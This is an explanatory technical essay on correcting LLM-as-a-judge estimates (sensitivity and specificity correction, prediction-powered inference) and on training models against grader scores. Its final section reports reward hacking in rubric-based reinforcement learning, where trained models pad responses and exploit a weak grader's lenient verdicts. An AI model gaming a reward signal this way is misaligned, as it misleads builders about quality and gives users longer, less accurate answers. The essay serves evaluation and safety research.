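A grader can be wrong about many single answers and still help estimate a system's overall success rate, as long as the builder knows how often it makes each kind of error. Suppose it says yes to 60% of a system's answers. On labelled answers, it recognises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. Its yes answers include 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. If θ is the true success rate,

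$$0.60 = 0.90\,\theta + 0.20\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{yes rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.571$$

To check this with 1,000 answers, 571 good ones produce 514 yeses and 429 bad ones produce 86, which makes 600.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. With 1,000 graded answers and labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval in the example is roughly 0.49 to 0.65. The uncorrected yes rate would give an interval of 0.57 to 0.63, which is too narrow and has the wrong centre.

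The correction isn't always worth making. If the builder had ignored the grader and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the system, the interval would have been about 0.50 to 0.64, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. At 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise for true success rates between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of seven graders reached the required accuracy on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

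The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same on the new answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains accurate when the share of good answers changes but the error rates do not. The error rates will probably change if the answers become harder to judge or a new system writes in a style the grader favours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, to 65,704 pairs. This is reasonable only if the labelled pairs resemble the rest.

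Comparing two systems is harder, because each can have its own error rates and each correction adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, so even its direction was unclear.

A weak grader can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found only about 20% of the known kinds of failure in a system that handled customer transactions. If such a grader never raised a false alarm and reported failures in 5% of conversations, the true rate would be about 25%. If it reported none, the builder would learn very little, because the grader might be missing whole types of failure.

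Prediction-powered estimates use the labels differently. The grader scores a large set of texts, and people label a small random sample from the same source. The builder takes the grader's average on the large set and adds its average error on the small one:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's mean, unlabelled} + (\text{people's mean} - \text{grader's mean, labelled})$$

Suppose the mean yes-probability is 0.75 on 8,400 unlabelled responses. On 100 labelled responses, the mean is 0.78, and people say yes to 62%. The estimate of how often people would say yes is then 0.75 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.59. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the term in parentheses corrects for their average error. Builders commonly refine this by multiplying both grader means by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor grader has less influence.

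The method saves labels only if the scores follow the labels closely. With the best weight and a very large unlabelled set, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where *r* is the correlation between scores and labels. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by 13%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. A weak correlation may explain why the method didn't help Lin, whose intervals for the share of people who reached the depression threshold were 25 percentage points wide with 40 labels alone and 27 points wide with the grader's scores added.

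Divekar and Majumder extended the method to search results, where people label individual products but the goal is to estimate the share of relevant products in each query's top results. Claude 3 models gave their confidence as phrases from "About Even" to "Almost Certain", which the program converted to numbers, so the study did not test token probabilities. On a public dataset with 30 labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's scores reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

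They then used 100 labelled and 8,400 unlabelled queries to compare two ways of rewriting shoppers' searches. With partial matches counted as irrelevant, the estimate was 60.3% for the first version and 59.4% for the second. In a later experiment on real customers, the first version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%. The second version had been slightly ahead on the grader's scores alone, so the correction reversed the ranking. But the first version was also ahead on the 100 human labels alone.

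### Training a model on the score

The hardest use is training, where a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to produce more like the ones that score highest. A response can score high because it is good or because the grader overrates it. If quality and grading error are unrelated and vary by the same amount, about half of the top responses' advantage in score comes from error. Training then makes those errors more common. For example, if padding raises the yes-probability by 0.09, the model can learn to pad, and soon most of its responses will differ from those the builder used to validate the grader.

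In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different graders, each of which gave one overall rating based on the same checklists. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored from 0.296 to 0.339. Changing the grader therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the 0.039 gained in the weakest training run.

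Responses also became much longer. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, 4.2% of the untrained model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 97.0% after training with gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-4o mini was the grader, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

Averaging the ratings of two graders gave 0.307, between their separate results of 0.296 and 0.338. A more selective method did better. It computed an expected rating from each grader's token probabilities and gave less weight to a grader whose probabilities were spread over several ratings. It also ignored responses on which the graders differed by more than 30% of the scale. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, this method reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single grader, but it fell to 0.330 without the rule for ignoring disagreements.

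This evidence for using token probabilities in training is promising but not yet strong. On a science test with five training runs per method, the lead over the best single grader was only 0.412 to 0.406, which could be chance. The HealthBench intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. In tests with another pair of graders, the score was 0.301 with a disagreement limit of 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%, which suggests that the score depends partly on luck in training.

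Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for learned errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a grader's printed verdicts on whether each checklist item was met as the reward. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the items that the training grader had begun to accept. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share of these items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

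The weaker grader often accepted responses that met only part of an item, left the required point unstated or merely mentioned the right topic. The stronger grader made these kinds of error about one-seventh as often. The two papers reached different results for GPT-4o mini, which Liu, Harrington and colleagues found to be the best single grader on HealthBench. GPT-4o mini also marked their test, but the methods ranked similarly when another model did the marking. Giving one overall rating may be easier for a weak grader than checking every item.

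Even with a better grader, gpt-oss-120b, training on medical prompts improved what the checklists measured at the expense of qualities they gave little weight. The three checking models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out.

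Anyone who trains a model on yes-probabilities should keep a second grader and some human labels out of the training, and regularly use both to check fresh responses. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the training score kept rising to the end, but performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Stopping when HealthBench performance stopped improving would have kept the better model.
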